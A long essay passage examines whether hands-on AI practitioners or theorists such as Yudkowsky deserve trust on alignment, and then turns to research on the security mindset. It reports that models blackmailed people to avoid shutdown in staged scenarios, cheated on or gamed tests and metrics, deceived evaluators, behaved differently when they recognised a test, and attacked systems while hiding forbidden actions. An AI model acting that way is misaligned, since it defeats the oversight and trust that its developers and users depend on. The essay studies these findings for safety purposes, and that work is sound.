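Its example came from the history of neural networks. Training a network is like walking downhill in fog, where each step makes the network's errors slightly smaller. For a long time, researchers thought on theoretical grounds that the walker might get stuck in a shallow dip far above the valley floor, and that networks might fail to learn as a result. This turned out not to be much of an obstacle. But theory did little to predict adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered so slightly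 that a person would hardly notice, but that cause the network to make a gross mistake.

Theory therefore failed in both directions. But adversarial examples also surprised the people who built the networks, so the history is better evidence for doing experiments than for trusting experimenters' hunches. A pessimist could add that adversarial examples, which everyone missed, are a security flaw.

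Anthropic also said that outsiders can't do all of this work by querying a finished model, and that researchers have to develop models in-house to study their internals or change how they learn. If so, the relevant experience is largely confined to people at a few companies, and most of their critics could not get it.

### Leike's memo

Jan Leike, a senior alignment researcher at Anthropic, has written optimistically about alignment since 2022. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he argued that the problem "increasingly looks solvable".

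Leike's main worry had been reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. Some theorists expected this to produce models that pursue goals of their own and hide the fact. Early results looked bad. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tests, OpenAI's o1 often deceived people in evaluations, and most models of that generation would blackmail someone in a staged scenario to avoid being shut down. In early 2025, Leike was nervous enough to write an internal memo about it.

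He said the memo had aged badly. Between May and November 2025, each new Claude model did better in automated audits, in which one AI tries to draw another into misbehaving and a third judges the transcript. OpenAI's and Google's models improved too. He thought the most important lesson was that simple interventions work very well. To stop the blackmail, his colleagues made some example transcripts, prompts for reinforcement learning and data for the system that assigns rewards.

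Leike has about as much hands-on experience as anyone, but it did not let him predict how the next few months would go. He changed his mind after seeing the measurements. That is to his credit, but it means the measurements deserve more weight than his earlier intuition about models.

### What the know-how consists of

Part of the skill is reading training curves, which plot a model's score as training proceeds. When a score on programming tests rises steeply, someone who has seen many such curves will wonder whether the model has become better at programming or has found a way to fool the tests, and will open the transcripts to check. The skill also includes choosing training data and guessing whether an improvement will carry over to situations the data did not cover.

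Practitioners also learn to distrust good results. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a review of recent work on the insides of neural networks, describes how a team at Anthropic evaluated Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour and got a score of 0%, which someone with no experience of models might well have reported. The researchers were suspicious, so they identified the pattern of activity inside the network that went with recognizing a test and subtracted it. When they ran the evaluation again, the score rose to 8%.

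But experience does not make people reliable at this. Arcadia Impact's alignment team examined the logs of research that AI agents did under human direction. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* reports that a researcher who knew the task well had missed that one agent spent part of its time gaming the metric. Cotton-Barratt (2026) says in *Three types of automated alignment work* that designing the measurements is often the hardest part of experimental alignment research.

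"Research taste", the sense of which questions are worth months of work, is even harder to describe. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, has published exercises for developing it. In one, a student lists some research ideas, a mentor scores each from 1 to 10, and they discuss the scores. Olah also recommends knowing your subject in more detail than any paper records. He memorized the behaviour of hundreds of neurons in an image-recognition network so that he would always have cases to test an idea against. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of neural networks, likewise advises people to learn from mentors, because it can take months to learn from a project whether the idea behind it was any good.

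This is apprenticeship as Polanyi described it, with the same risk that students will copy their mentors' mistakes. Nanda's team says in *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* that its researchers' skills and tastes transferred well to problems outside their specialty. The case for trusting practitioners about future AI requires their skills and tastes to transfer much further than that.

Much of the know-how is now written down. Teams at Anthropic publish the prompts they used, the order of the steps and the results of leaving a step out. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) even includes minor points that the researchers don't expect to write a paper about, and asks readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. But the company said in 2023 that it generally doesn't publish its research on making models more capable, because it doesn't want to speed that work up.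 In Collins's terms, the knowledge it withholds is relational.

### Teaching Claude why

*Teaching Claude Why* (2026) is the most detailed recent account of what hands-on work can teach. In it, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed people in tests. In one scenario, the model reads a company's emails and learns that an executive named Kyle is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. In two other scenarios, the model can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

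The team considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat and included no examples of the model using tools and acting on its own. In such situations, the model apparently fell back on what it had learned from the Internet, where stories about AIs facing shutdown tend to end badly. Misbehaviour was even more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

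Training on similar scenarios was the obvious remedy, but it helped surprisingly little. The researchers had Claude generate thousands of scenarios and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which it resisted temptation. They then generated new transcripts with extra instructions that led the model to discuss its ethical reasons openly, and deleted those instructions before training. The model's actions were equally good in both sets, but training on the transcripts with more reasoning worked far better.

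Finally, the researchers tried conversations that looked quite different from the test. In these, a *user* facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the model gives a thoughtful answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The table shows average misbehaviour on the three scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.

| Additional training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
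|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, model resists | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, model resists and gives ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice data achieved the same result with about one twenty-eighth of the text. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude reread each answer alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it. When the researchers skipped that step, misbehaviour went back up to 19%.

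Kutasov and colleagues wanted to reduce misbehaviour beyond these scenarios, so they also ran a separate automated audit covering a wider range of it. Training on advice improved the audit results, but training on scenarios like the test did not. They concluded that training too close to a test is risky, because it stops the test from revealing misbehaviour without removing much of that misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received such training, almost never committed blackmail in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

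That weakens one of Leike's examples. He wrote that this kind of misbehaviour fell to essentially zero "starting with Sonnet 4.5", but the result for that model was weaker evidence than it seemed. His broader claim still stands because it also rests on the audits, in which Opus 4.5 did well.

The team also tried training on documents about the constitution together with fictional stories of AIs behaving admirably. In one experiment, this cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. More surprisingly, putting the instruction to "stop at nothing" in front of well-behaved answers during training made the model behave better afterwards, even though the instruction normally makes it behave worse.

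It's hard to imagine anyone deriving these results from theory alone, but Kutasov and colleagues didn't foresee all of them either. They describe several as surprising, including how little the obvious remedy achieved, and admit that they don't fully understand why some of the methods work. They knew what was worth trying and could try it quickly, which is a valuable skill but different from knowing the results in advance. One team's surprises are a small sample, and surveys in which researchers predict experimental results are a better test of foresight.

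They also found that the gains lasted through further reinforcement learning. But in December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in the same company's later *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

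The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues found both a method that generalized and one that did not. But Lindsey's account is later and broader. After it, it is hard to argue that people become optimistic just by working with models. Lindsey also reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Practitioners develop much of their intuition about models by reading what the models write, so they may learn less about newer models from the same amount of reading.

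### Experience against trial and error

If hands-on researchers know things that they can't easily write down, they should outperform someone who has only read the literature. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) came close to testing this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to devise training methods against known failures such as deception and flattery, and gave the same problems to AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour, checked the score and tried again.

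The researchers scored each method by how much of the available improvement it achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while six human researchers closed 20%. Across all ten failures, the best AI methods beat the human ones. Giving the agents the humans' ideas to start from did not improve their results.

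Anthropic set nine AI agents to work on training a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. *Automated alignment researchers* reports that after 800 hours of combined work, costing about $18,000, the agents had closed 97% of the performance gap between the weaker model and the strong model trained on correct answers. A method that humans had tuned did far worse.

Eight hours is not long, and the agents could presumably try many more ideas than a person could. Still, persistence seems able to make up for a lack of taste when there is a reliable score to improve. The agents either didn't need or rediscovered whatever the 28 researchers knew but had never written down. Collins would probably call such knowledge relational.

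The result doesn't extend to problems without a reliable score. Anthropic notes that its audits are only a stand-in for real-world misbehaviour. Leike wrote that his team had made little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", where even the people in charge struggle to judge which answer is better, and that they didn't really know why. He thought taste took up only a small part of researchers' time and that models could compensate by trying many things and filtering the results. But somebody has to choose the filter, so taste matters most where it is hardest to check whether anyone has it. The same difficulty applies to Yudkowsky's intuition.

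### The theorists reply

MIRI's researchers do not dispute that people at AI companies know a lot about present models. They doubt that this knowledge will apply to AI that is smarter than people. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, point out that AI has often passed through the human level very quickly. In the board game Go, it went in about a year from never having beaten even the weakest professional to never losing to the best. If AI research goes the same way, practitioners will have little time to get used to systems at their own level before they face much stronger ones. (The pessimists' further claim, that present methods will stop working above some capability threshold, raises separate questions about evidence.)

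Leike concedes part of this. He says that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what their models produce, and he calls aligning superhuman AI an unsolved problem. But he argues that researchers don't have to solve it themselves if they can build an AI that is about as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. In his view, they will be able to check the AI's work because alignment research is their own field, and the AI can then take on the harder problem.

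*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) disputes how much that checking will achieve. Research that is hard to supervise will contain errors that nobody notices, whether people or AIs do it. AI researchers that share the same weights and training data will also tend to make the same errors, so a hundred findings that agree may be little better evidence than one. Coral made the same mathematical point about the seven keys. Human researchers also share biases, but the paper argues that errors in the AIs' work will probably be harder to spot.

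Some practitioners go further than Leike and say that we have already learned something about the hard part of the problem from existing models. Older arguments led people to expect that a generally intelligent machine would pursue some goal ruthlessly, but language models learn from human writing and usually act more like people. This is evidence against those arguments, though it is weaker evidence about future systems that learn mostly by reinforcement, which is the kind of training that worried Leike.

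Theorists also object that skill at making AI capable is not skill at aligning it. *Prosaic AI alignment* (Morgan S, 2026) reprints a 2016 essay in which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano made this point. He thought people might build human-level AI with familiar methods and learn nothing that made alignment more approachable. The blackmail results fit this worry quite well, since Anthropic had taught Claude 4 to act on its own before its safety training covered such situations. But the people who closed that gap used the ordinary skills of model training. Christiano thought researchers should start right away on aligning the kind of AI they already knew how to build, and did not conclude that theory should come first or that the work was hopeless.

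Self-interest may also bias practitioners. Anthropic sells the models whose alignment its employees assess. When the company explained in 2023 why it expected rapid AI progress, it wrote that "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development", and the same worry applies to its views on safety. Practitioners can answer that they publish embarrassing results and don't all agree with each other. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), thinks most current models are pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) offers the intuition that models are becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough to match the rising stakes.

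This is a good answer to the charge that practitioners say whatever suits their employers. It doesn't rule out a subtler selection bias, because someone who thinks alignment is hopeless is unlikely to take a job building advanced AI. MIRI's researchers have a stake too, having argued for years that the problem is extremely hard.

### One argument, two camps

The two camps use the same argument to reach opposite conclusions. Each says that years of a certain kind of work have taught its members to see something others miss, that they can't put all of it into words, and that their judgment should therefore count for more. Each can also explain away the other's disagreement. Yudkowsky thinks most people who train models can't see the difficulty, and they think he lacks experience with what he is talking about.

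A reader who dismisses Yudkowsky's intuition about superhuman AI because nobody can check it should also dismiss a practitioner's feeling that today's methods will keep working. Trusting practitioners because of their long experience while giving Yudkowsky no credit for his would be just as inconsistent.

The fair way to judge both camps is by their track records, as it is for radiologists. Practitioners have at least the beginnings of a track record on how current models behave, mistakes included, and on that subject they deserve more trust than someone who has never trained a model. Neither camp has a track record on AI far more capable than people.

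Practitioners can also make clearer how much they are asking outsiders to take on trust. In a footnote to its 2023 statement, Anthropic tried to estimate how soon AI would match people at most tasks. GPT-3, an early language model, had taken about 250 times as much computation as its predecessor, GPT-2, and the company expected another thousandfold increase within five years. Many of its staff, who knew the models well, felt this would be enough to reach human-level performance on most tasks. Anthropic called that feeling "informed intuition" and said most of the disagreement inside the company was about it. It then listed the facts that anyone could look up, and claimed only that they supported a better than 10% chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade.

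## The case that an intuition nobody can check should not persuade others

Ngo wanted Yudkowsky to separate what outsiders could check from what they had to take on trust, as Anthropic had done with its forecast. In the discussion that followed their conversations, Ngo agreed that someone with a theory should rely on his own intuitions. But he asked what everyone else should believe, given that they don't have time to acquire those intuitions.

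The critics can grant that Yudkowsky may be right and still argue that listeners have no more reason to defer to him than to a radiologist whose verdicts nobody has confirmed.

### A request for predictions

In their second conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about expected utility theory, which describes how a consistent agent chooses. The agent gives each possible outcome a value and a probability, and takes the action with the highest total:

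expected utility = sum of (probability of each outcome × value of that outcome)

In expected utility theory, a 30% chance of something worth 100 to you, and otherwise nothing, has an expected utility of 30, so you should prefer it to a certain 25. Yudkowsky thinks that any mind able to solve many new problems will weigh its options in roughly this way, and so will look for ways to get whatever it values, including ways its makers would hate. Much of his pessimism depends on this idea, so Ngo asked what the theory had successfully predicted.

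Yudkowsky first cited the Moon landings, which people achieved with brains that evolution had shaped for life on the savanna. Ngo said he wanted successes that somebody had used the theory to predict. Yudkowsky replied that there aren't many, because most of what a deep theory predicts is already common sense. He imagined an evolutionary psychologist announcing that humans will enjoy activities connected with reproduction, such as orgasms. Everyone knew that, but creatures could have evolved to enjoy rolling down hills instead. Similarly, he said, utility theory predicts that people want some things more than others, and that someone who wants money will look for a way around a regulation that stops him from making it.

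Yudkowsky was right that a familiar fact can support a theory. The strength of that support depends on how surprising the fact would be if the theory were false. But people who act from habit or rough rules of thumb also want some things more than others and dodge regulations. These facts therefore do little to support the strong version of the theory he needs, in which a capable AI pursues its goals consistently even in situations unlike its training.

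The theory is also very flexible. Ngo had asked earlier about an agent that turns down money out of a sense of honour. A utility theorist can explain this by saying the agent also values honour. But if the theorist can add a new value whenever a choice looks odd, no choice can count against the theory.

Yudkowsky next answered that there is very little to test the theory on. He knew of only two major examples of general problem-solving, natural selection and human beings. He said people can either reason carefully about what a theory implies for those two, or profess modesty while relying on another theory they haven't stated. He would love to have detailed predictions confirmed by experiment, but he implied that this was unrealistic. Ngo thought that having so few examples made it worse that nobody had used the theory to predict anything new about even those two.

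Ngo worried mainly that people who find a theory that fits the known facts beautifully tend to overestimate how much those facts support it. He said that people smarter than either of them had made this mistake, and that falsifiable predictions are about the only reliable protection against it.

That same morning, for example, Yudkowsky had admitted that in his 2008 debate with Robin Hanson he concentrated on AI that improves itself and missed a duller possibility, that powerful AI could come from using a great deal of computing power. He maintained that his argument about self-improvement was still correct and that other things had happened first. Ngo answered that such an argument has an unstated premise, that nothing else will come along and make it less relevant, and that adding this premise turns a correct argument about the wrong subject into an incorrect one. Yudkowsky accepted this.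 An outsider can't judge whether that premise holds from the elegance of the theory.

Yudkowsky also complained that Ngo wanted a show of humility that would achieve nothing. He gave the example of a man lost in a forest, who doesn't lament that he has no experimentally confirmed theory of forests. The man makes his best guess about which way is north and starts walking, with less confidence than if he had a map. Ngo replied that he thought they were less lost than Yudkowsky did, so weaknesses in the theory that they were lost mattered a good deal. The analogy is a fair defence of acting on uncertain judgment, but it gives a companion with a different guess about north no reason to follow.

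In the later discussion, Yudkowsky said Ngo was asking the wrong kind of question and should ask how anyone knows that a real AI will resemble the abstraction. He argued that people would have asked Newton how he knew that the planets moved as his equations said, rather than asking him to prove that calculus was powerful by showing them something valuable it had produced. Ngo answered that he couldn't ask about the resemblance until he knew exactly what the abstraction was. He had the same trouble with the financier George Soros's theory of "reflexivity", because he couldn't tell what followed from it and what Soros was reading into it. Ngo thought a full explanation would be best, but Yudkowsky said he couldn't give one. Ngo's second choice was advance predictions, because a vague metaphor is unlikely to produce them.

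### "Trust me"

One reader thought that Yudkowsky's appeal to homework he couldn't specify amounted to "Trust me." The reader argued that if Einstein had announced the conclusions of special relativity but refused to show the derivation, saying that his listeners needed to study the equations, he would have been right on both points. His listeners still should have moved only a little towards his view, as far as his general reputation justified. In this reader's opinion, science largely consists of publishing the homework so that other people can find the mistakes.

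The reader was responding to the sympathetic reconstruction of "deep knowledge", whose author replied that outsiders can partly check Yudkowsky's idea. They can identify the successful theories it is supposed to summarize and see whether they can derive those theories from it. Then they can apply the idea to other problems and see whether it rules out a useful share of the possible answers. This takes a lot of work, but the author pointed out that deciding it isn't worth the time is different from saying no check exists.

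That is a fair answer to the charge that Yudkowsky offers nothing except his word. But the first half of the check only tests how well the idea fits past successes, which is where Ngo thought able people go wrong. The second half is a better test, as long as the person applying the idea doesn't already know the answers.

Another problem is who decides what the idea means. The author reported that an old passage by Yudkowsky had once seemed to be about making predictions but, on rereading, seemed to be about ruling things out. This made another reader uneasy, because believers also find new meanings in the Bible when the facts change. The author answered that a claim of impossibility is definite, since one working perpetual motion machine would refute the claim that nobody can build one. That is true of perpetual motion, but it helps with alignment only if the pessimist specifies which designs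 are impossible and what would count as one of them working.

### What bacteria could show

One reader who shared Yudkowsky's intuition made an advance prediction about bacteria. A bacterium needs energy, amino acids, fats for its membrane and so on, and it can often convert one substance into another and back. If turning A into B uses a unit of fuel that turning B back into A doesn't return, a cell that did both at once would waste fuel. The reader predicted that the cell would suppress one of the two reactions, depending on whether it had more A or more B.

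So far this is common sense, but the theory extends it to any number of reactions. It implies that you can assign a value to every substance so that the cell runs a reaction only if the products are worth at least as much as the ingredients. If v stands for value, the two reactions in the example require:

A into B: v(A) + v(fuel) ≤ v(B)

B into A: v(B) ≤ v(A)

Together these give v(fuel) ≤ 0, so fuel would be worthless to a cell that ran both reactions. In a large network, a single set of values has to satisfy a condition like this for every active reaction, and a biologist could find that no set does unless fuel is worth nothing.

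Probability matters when an organism stores something for later, such as fat. The value of the store should be a weighted average of its value in the different environments the organism might face, and the weights should be consistent.

The reader had not seen any experiments that tested the prediction, which Ngo welcomed as a very useful example. But the prediction has a loophole, because a cell might burn energy to keep a concentration steady or to respond quickly, and then the apparent waste is useful. The reader expected some exceptions of this kind, and said that it would count heavily against the theory if biologists investigated one and found no hidden benefit. Physicists likewise look for an overlooked energy source when a heat engine seems impossibly efficient. But physicists can measure energy, whereas biologists who find no benefit can always suppose that they haven't looked hard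 enough.

If the prediction succeeded, it would show that utility theory describes something in nature that nobody designed to fit it. That would partly answer Ngo's suspicion that the theory is precise only in artificial settings. It would show much less about AI. As the same reader noted, a system can have consistent values in this sense without choosing its actions for their results, and Yudkowsky's fears are about systems that do choose this way. A bacterium can avoid wasting fuel without planning. Natural selection has also selected against wasteful bacteria for billions of years, and training may not put similar pressure on a neural network. A failed prediction might be more informative, because if selection that severe doesn't produce consistent values, there is less reason to expect them from training.

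Another reader suggested counting the successes of reinforcement learning, which are at least about AI. Many of its methods start with random values for each situation and adjust them until they satisfy this equation:

value of a situation = immediate reward + value of the best situation that can come next

DeepMind used a method of this kind to build programs that play Atari games. But its engineers chose the equation, so the result shows that utility theory is a good way to build an agent. Yudkowsky needs the stronger result that the same structure appears in networks whose builders didn't put it there.

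### Unfalsifiable stories of doom

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that AI trained by anything like present methods will end up with strange preferences of its own, much as evolution produced people who like ice cream. It also argues that once such an AI is powerful enough, it will kill everyone as a side effect of getting what it wants.

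That November, the co-founders of Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, replied in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book offers parables in place of evidence (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). In the chapter on the book's central claim, they found a dialogue of roughly 800 words between two aliens, more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI company, and practically no research on real networks. They said it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof, but they wanted the theory to yield testable predictions about weaker systems too, and called it "functionally unfalsifiable" if it did not.

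The book's online appendix does list six kinds of misbehaviour by existing AI, including Claude Opus 4's blackmail, ChatGPT's flattery and an episode in which xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues replied that these are all recognizably human vices, so they fit a theory of "human drives" better than one of alien drives.

They also offered evidence. Millions of people use AI every day, in situations its training didn't cover, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company noticed problems and patched them. Evolution is a poor model of training, they argued, because it can adjust only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, while training adjusts every connection in the network. They thought training was more like upbringing. A child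 who grows up where everyone considers it wrong to lend money at interest will very probably think so too.

Some of this is hard to reconcile with the essay's title. If blackmail and flattery are evidence against alien drives, then the theory of alien drives makes predictions about existing AI, and those predictions failed. That would make the theory false rather than unfalsifiable. Barnett and colleagues could reply that the theory was testable until its defenders began explaining the results away, and they do accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of declaring every new finding compatible with what they had always said. But "human drives" is also a flexible theory, since humans have shown almost every kind of bad behaviour.

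S.K., who answered the essay passage by passage, suggested that it is harder to find people behaving like OpenAI's GPT-4o, which developed a persona obsessed with spirals and told users to post about it on Reddit. S.K. also doubted that human drives would be reassuring, given how many Germans came to support the Nazis. And S.K. argued that the absence of AI plots means little, because no existing AI could survive without people or defeat them, so it would gain nothing by trying.

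This last reply weakens the argument from everyday use. So do the attacks that AI systems have since made on real computers, although those were far less serious than a plot to kill everyone. But pessimists who say that present good behaviour reveals little about future AI should be equally careful about what they infer from present bad behaviour.

After a supporter reposted Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter objected to its demand for empirical evidence. The commenter argued that if a person can think of a way for an AI to fake good behaviour during training, a sufficiently capable AI may think of it too, so people don't need to observe this in today's models to be concerned. That seems right, but it shows only that AI might deceive people, and the claim in the book's title is much stronger. Another commenter thought the word "alien" was a distraction,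 since a single human with superhuman abilities would also be dangerous, and wished the essay had answered the best version of the argument. Somebody else replied that strange preferences are central to the case Yudkowsky and Soares chose to publish.

Critics also disputed the comparison with evolution. Engineers adjust every connection in a network, but only through a scoring rule and an update formula simple enough to fit in a genome, so they may have much less control than the essay suggests. Anthropic's blackmail experiments give each side some support, because training changed the model's behaviour a great deal but the most obvious training data worked badly.

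One commenter on the forum addressed the suggestion that MIRI deserves credit for predicting how today's models misbehave. Researchers had seen AI exploit badly chosen rewards before MIRI existed. In a 1998 experiment, a simulated cyclist was rewarded for riding towards a goal but not penalised for riding away from it, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. A modern model's cheating on a programming test is therefore weak evidence for Yudkowsky's theory in particular, because people who had never heard of the theory expected the same thing.

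### Untestable, untested or stubborn

Critics who call the pessimists' view unfalsifiable may mean that nobody could ever test it, that nobody has tested it yet, or that the people who hold it would never change their minds. Critics would need different evidence to support each of these complaints.

Barnett and colleagues make the boldest claim, calling the book's approach "fundamentally untestable". By Popper's standard this is wrong, since the book's prediction would be falsified if somebody built superhuman AI and everyone survived. Vaguer versions of that prediction come close to being untestable, though. If a pessimist says only that "sufficiently advanced" AI will kill everyone, he can say of each harmless system that it wasn't advanced enough.

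Other pessimists expect no warning. Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024) describes a Berkeley conference debate in which many of them insisted that the end would be a complete surprise, because AI would hide its intentions. The post points out that they were in effect predicting that no future event would persuade even a few more investors, and treats this as a sign of a weak argument. That inference goes too far, because a real danger can give no warning. But people who expect no further evidence have to persuade others with the arguments they already have. If both sides expect the years before superhuman AI to look the same, the optimists can't cite uneventful years as evidence for their view.

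The complaint that the claim has not yet been tested has much better support. Ngo was making this complaint, and it is most of what Barnett and colleagues establish. Lawfare similarly called the book's central thesis unproven, because the risk of extinction depends on three open questions. None of this shows that the thesis is false.

The charge of stubbornness would normally matter little, because readers can judge a written argument without caring whether its author ever changes his mind. It matters more with an intuition, because readers have only the person to go by. If that person would feel the same whatever the evidence was, they can learn nothing about the evidence from the feeling.

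Gyges argues in *Against Doom & Pause AI* that AI pessimists don't base their position on evidence. Gyges says that powerful AI now needs far too much electricity to emerge in somebody's basement and that conveying human values to a language model has turned out to be fairly easy, yet the pessimists did not change their position after either development. Gyges also recommends *On Those Undefeatable Arguments for AI Doom*, an essay by the blogger 1a3orn, and concludes from it that people believe in inevitable doom more because the idea is compelling than because of any particular argument, and that having a lot of arguments is no merit in itself.

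Others have noticed the same pattern. A critic quoted in *the unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence* complains that if you rule out one path to extinction, a new one will appear. *varieties of doom* describes the feared outcomes as layers, where someone who stops believing in one transfers the anxiety to another. It gives this as a reason discussion rarely changes anyone's mind.

A person who moves on to another argument when one fails may still be arguing in good faith, since a conclusion with several independent supports should survive the loss of one. But each loss should lower their confidence a little, and if it never does, they probably weren't relying on those arguments.

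Yudkowsky has changed his mind about how AI will develop. He told Ngo that he had "shifted a lot" because of deep learning and AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered board games by playing against itself. But Lawfare observes that his pessimism has stayed stable since 2022, although much else in AI has changed. He could reasonably reply that Gyges's examples miss his main point, because an AI can understand what people value without caring about it. His answer would be stronger if he named in advance some observation, short of survival, that would make him less pessimistic. Gyges does this for the opposite view, saying that much more energy-efficient AI would be a reason to worry.

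## Is security mindset a real skill that can be taught and measured?

Yudkowsky's case would be stronger if somebody had measured security mindset and found it to be as rare as he thinks. Computer security is the obvious field in which to measure it, because it has professionals, university courses and a constant supply of flawed systems. Researchers can give people a flawed program and count how many find the flaw. A few have done so, but seldom to test whether training helps.

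### What professionals say about it

In *The security mindset*, Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues (2023) studied what the phrase means to people who work in security. Some employers ask for the mindset and some teachers try to cultivate it, but it has no agreed definition. The researchers interviewed 21 professionals who strongly identified with a minimal description of it and grouped their answers into themes.

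The mindset that emerged from the interviews has three connected parts. "Monitoring" is staying alert for anything that looks wrong, "investigating" is examining it to find the flaw, and "evaluating" is judging how much the flaw matters in the wider context. The interviewees said they spotted flaws automatically, as Polanyi would have expected, and most thought their curiosity had led them to the habit. The three parts develop in different ways, so there may be no single answer to whether the mindset can be taught. The interviewees mostly liked having it, but some mentioned strain on their mental health, work and relationships.

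This list doesn't match Yudkowsky's two halves very well. Monitoring and investigating both find flaws, which is mostly what he calls ordinary paranoia. None of the three parts is about redesigning a system so that its safety rests on fewer assumptions, although Coral insists that professionals have that in mind too. They may well, and the description they started from may have led them to talk about flaws.

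Interviews like these can't show that the mindset makes anyone better at the job, because everyone in the sample already believed they had it. Amber asked Coral how she knew she was one of the rare people with security mindset, and the confidence of 21 interviewees doesn't answer that question. Some researchers doubt that a single mindset exists, and would replace the idea with several attitudes suited to different jobs in building software.

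Ratings of job performance don't reveal a special talent either. *Validation of Cyber Test for Future Soldiers*, about a set of tests for selecting military cyber staff, cites research on 139 people in security jobs whose superiors rated their work. Skill at detecting errors correlated with the ratings at only 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in ratings. The correlation for conscientiousness was slightly higher, at 0.30, and technical knowledge had no significant relationship with the ratings. But a superior's rating is a rough measure of someone's ability to see flaws that everybody else has missed.

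### Being told to look

People who seem to lack talent for security are sometimes just not paying attention to it. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them software engineers, to review 160 lines of code for registering users of a website. The researchers had planted two flaws in the code. When the database reported an error, the program copied the user's password into a log file in plain text. The program also hashed passwords, which was Coral's remedy, but it used MD5, an old hash function that is no longer secure.

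One group of reviewers got no special instructions. The others learned that the researchers were interested in security problems, and two of these groups also got a checklist. The shorter checklist contained only questions relevant to this code.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found the weak hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
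| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

The instruction came with a definition of a vulnerability but no training, so reviewers must already have known enough to find many of the flaws they would otherwise have missed. Another possible explanation for the bad security that Coral sees all over the Internet, then, is that plenty of people could have noticed the problems but weren't looking. But more than half of the reviewers who were looking still missed the password in the log. The checklists made no significant difference, which fits Coral's view that a handful of maxims won't turn people into good security designers.

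Relevant experience seemed to help. The only person who found the logged password without being told to look worked at a bank that warned its staff about this sort of mistake. Years of professional experience made no significant difference, but reviewers who said they actively think about vulnerabilities when writing code were more likely to find the password.

Braz's earlier paper, *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), reports that many developers overlooked a common flaw but found it once the researchers warned them it was there. Prompting also changes how people write code. Naiakshina and others, cited by Braz and colleagues, gave 40 computer science students a task that involved storing passwords and told only half of them to make it secure. Twelve of those 20 achieved some level of security, and none of the other students did.

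A good test also has to count false alarms. In another study, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known flaws. Nobody found all seven, and developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones. People who seem good at finding flaws may therefore partly just be more willing to call things flawed. Someone who rejected every alignment proposal would be right about all the bad ones without showing that he could tell them from good ones.

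### Classes in thinking like an attacker

None of these experiments trained anybody. Teachers of security do, but it is hard to tell from their courses how well the training works.

Tadayoshi Kohno started a blog for his computer security students in 2007. In the University of Washington's *How to think like a security professional* (2007), he told them that the mindset does not come naturally to most people but that the blog would help them develop it. He expected some of the technical material to be out of date in ten years, but hoped they would apply the mindset to new technologies for the rest of their lives. Schneier had doubts about teaching the mindset but recommended the course as an interesting attempt to do so.

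The students wrote "security reviews", in which they considered how somebody might attack a product or system. The University of Washington's *Security Review* (2008) was about the human heart, so at least one student could apply this kind of thinking to something very unlike a computer. But finding out whether the course helped students find flaws would require comparing them with students who hadn't taken it, on systems with known flaws. Roesner and Kohno, in *Computer Security & Privacy Educational Resources and Modules*, now offer other teachers an assignment that combines the security mindset with science fiction.

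The exam that Coral mentions, on the first 100 digits of pi, became better known after Schneier wrote about it in *Teaching the Security Mindset* (2012). Conti and Caroland describe in *Embracing the Kobayashi Maru* how they gave it to 20 students on a government cyber warfare course. They told the students to cheat and said they would fail anyone they caught, but they caught nobody. One student wrote the digits in Chinese. Another printed them on a fake textbook cover, which he stuck on with hair spray. A third learned ten digits and made up the other ninety, guessing correctly that his teachers wouldn't check.

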